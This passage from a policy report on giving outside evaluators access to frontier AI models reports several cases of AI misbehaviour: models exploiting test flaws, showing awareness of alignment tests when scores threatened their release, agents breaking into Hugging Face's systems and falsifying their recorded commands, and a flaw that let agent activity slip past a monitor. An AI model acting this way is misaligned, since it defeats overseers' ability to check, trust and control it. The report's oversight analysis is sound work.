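*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels to map the security risks of outside evaluation. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Its matrix rates each kind of access against each kind of risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, and "medium" means that the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route.

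The row for reading a model's internals, without permission to change them, works out as follows:

| Risk | Rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Someone copies the weights |
| Reconstruction of its abilities | Medium | Someone copies the architecture or other design ideas |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Reading alone changes nothing |
| Bypassing safeguards | Medium | Knowledge of the internals helps someone design an attack |
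| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Attackers exploit what they learn about the architecture |
| Accidental exposure | High | A badly configured storage system reveals the weights |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Someone gets into the research environment |
| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Not applicable | None listed |

The matrix suggests reducing the risk of theft through enclaves, logs of each session, environments that block exports, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. For accidental exposure, it adds security training and a duty to report incidents.

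The row combines activations, weights and architecture, so its high rating for theft doesn't show how risky activations are by themselves. An evaluator who sees one layer's activations for 100 prompts poses a much smaller risk than one who can open the weights file. The matrix also has no separate row for summaries. A company could use the matrix to decide which threats to consider, but would need calculations like the earlier ones to decide how many activations or scores to release.

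Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary prompting as a medium risk for theft but a high risk for bypassing safeguards, because prompts are the main way to bypass them. So not all risks increase with depth of access. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and expect them to change with circumstances and further research.

The two papers also use the same labels slightly differently. The RUSI version includes selected activations in AL2 and the weights in AL3. In the January proposal, AL2 includes no activations, and AL3 doesn't require handing over the weights. An evaluator who reports "AL2 access" might therefore have seen some activations or none, so they would do better to list the signals they received.

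### How much an audit relies on the company's word

Even an auditor with deep access to a model may have to rely on the company's statements about some facts, such as whether customers use the same version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a second scale, which grades audits by how much confidence readers can place in them.

AAL-1, the lowest of its four levels, matches current best practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company's risks as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The authors recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The commitments and proofs described earlier would solve part of the problem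 by tying a result to a particular model.

For information that is too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or giving the auditors an AI-written summary. As with a verbalizer, the auditors couldn't tell whether the summary was accurate without seeing the original, though a colleague with on-site access could check samples of it.

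They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a finding about a model's features could lapse if the model is trained further.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses more on how to report a test. It recommends that evaluators state the claim they set out to test and show how they checked that the result is valid. For instance, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell by more than half, to about 6 hours.

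OpenAI says it gives evaluators the model's written reasoning where they need it to assess deception or awareness of tests, and that METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5. In one experiment, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might delay its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a version of the experiment without that incentive. This suspicion makes the correct answers weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

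That 52% leaves out any suspicion the model didn't put into words, which is one reason Apollo wants white-box access. The guidance does not mention activations or weights, and it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. This is a significant omission, because evaluators have the strongest reason to look beyond a model's outputs when they test for misalignment.

Its advice on reporting would still suit summaries of internals. A company publishing a feature list could state which claim the list supports, how it chose the prompts and layers, and how often the method failed, as Anthropic did for its attribution graphs.

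### Reporting how much reasoning could stay out of sight

A company can also disclose an important fact about its model's design without publishing the design. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the safety research organisation Redwood Research asks companies to report how much reasoning their models could do without writing it down. It proposes using a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the number of sequential steps a model can take before it has to produce something readable.

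By a simplified count, the 80-layer model in the earlier example goes through a chain of 160 steps, two per layer, before it writes a token. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen the chain, because attention in each layer reads only what the layers below have computed. If a new design fed a vector back to the first layer instead of writing a token, and did this for 1,000 rounds, the chain would have 160,000 steps, none of them visible in the output.

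Redwood suggests reporting approximate depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's depth. If that model also has 80 layers, the company would report a depth about 1,000 times that of the open-weight model. Readers would learn that the design leaves much more room for hidden reasoning, but not how the feedback works or what the weights are.

The figure should be approximate. If a company reported a ratio of exactly 1.25 for an ordinary transformer, readers could calculate that the model has 100 layers. Rounding would hide the number of layers but would still show a thousandfold change.

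Redwood wants the reports to cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false claims. This would be far easier to arrange than a zero-knowledge proof, but it would work only if employees know the facts and feel able to speak.

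Opaque serial depth indicates how much hidden reasoning a design permits, but not whether a trained model does any. So Redwood also proposes measuring what models can do without written reasoning and testing whether training can teach them to conceal their plans. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Opaque serial depth can also miss hidden communication between models, because two models that share parts of their internal memory might exchange a lot of information with only a small increase in depth.

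### Two duties in the EU Code

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators access to their models and to protect the models' weights, which it calls parameters, against theft. Appendix 3.5, as Charnock and colleagues quote it in their paper on embedded assessments, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The RUSI paper quotes a commitment to give these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures.

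These duties conflict most clearly over what evaluators may take away. The activations from the earlier audit of 1,000 transcripts would be 20 times the size of the weights. Evaluators could reasonably want a copy to analyse without the company watching, and the company could just as reasonably refuse to let so much data leave. Protected machines that release only scores make it easier to satisfy both duties.

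Evaluators may want to run steering experiments, which can expose weights even when downloads are limited, so someone has to decide which interventions to allow and how many. The company can also learn an evaluator's secret test questions from security logs.

A cautious company can also read "appropriate" narrowly. Under the January paper's interpretation, signatories must provide at least black-box access. A company could give evaluators only that access, withhold every activation and cite its duty to protect the weights.

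### What Illinois and California require

American state laws focus on companies' safety practices more than on model internals. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements.

A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations. If neither the law nor the company's framework calls for tests of its model's activations, the company could probably pass without anyone outside having looked at them. The audit could still be valuable, for instance by finding that the company had skipped an evaluation it had promised.

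California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries need not include the evidence behind the assessments.

### Evaluators inside the company

The leading companies' 2026 pledges go further than the legal provisions in that they would let outsiders work much as employees do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

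METR took part in two early assessments of this kind, both before the pledges. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They found that changing one software setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from another program, so that the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who received only a summary of the monitoring system would probably have missed it.

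The second assessment followed an incident during OpenAI's internal testing, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries with the help of AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

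Even the original records were misleading in places. METR and Redwood estimated that the transcripts omitted about 10% of the agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and results differ from what had happened. Any summary based on the records alone would have repeated these errors. The evaluators also couldn't query the model involved, which made it harder to test their explanations.

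Neither visit was a study of activations. Charnock and colleagues recommend that future embedded evaluators also examine models' alignment, which they say might require white-box access to versions saved during training, among other kinds of access. How a model developed can't always be seen from its final version. During one stage of o3's training, for instance, written signs that it recognised tests rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo has suggested starting with tests that evaluators write and companies run on their own saved versions, before outsiders inspect the training process more directly.

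The embedded-assessment paper proposes that evaluators have a continuous presence and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Companies could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits for Anthropic. The OpenAI investigation had looser terms, which allowed the company to remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the visit.

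Employee-like access makes some secrets harder to protect. Evaluators may overhear a conversation about a training technique, and limiting downloads wouldn't prevent that. The paper suggests keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. It adds that evaluators under these restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

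The pledges are voluntary, so companies that host evaluators risk embarrassment and legal trouble that others can avoid by keeping them out.
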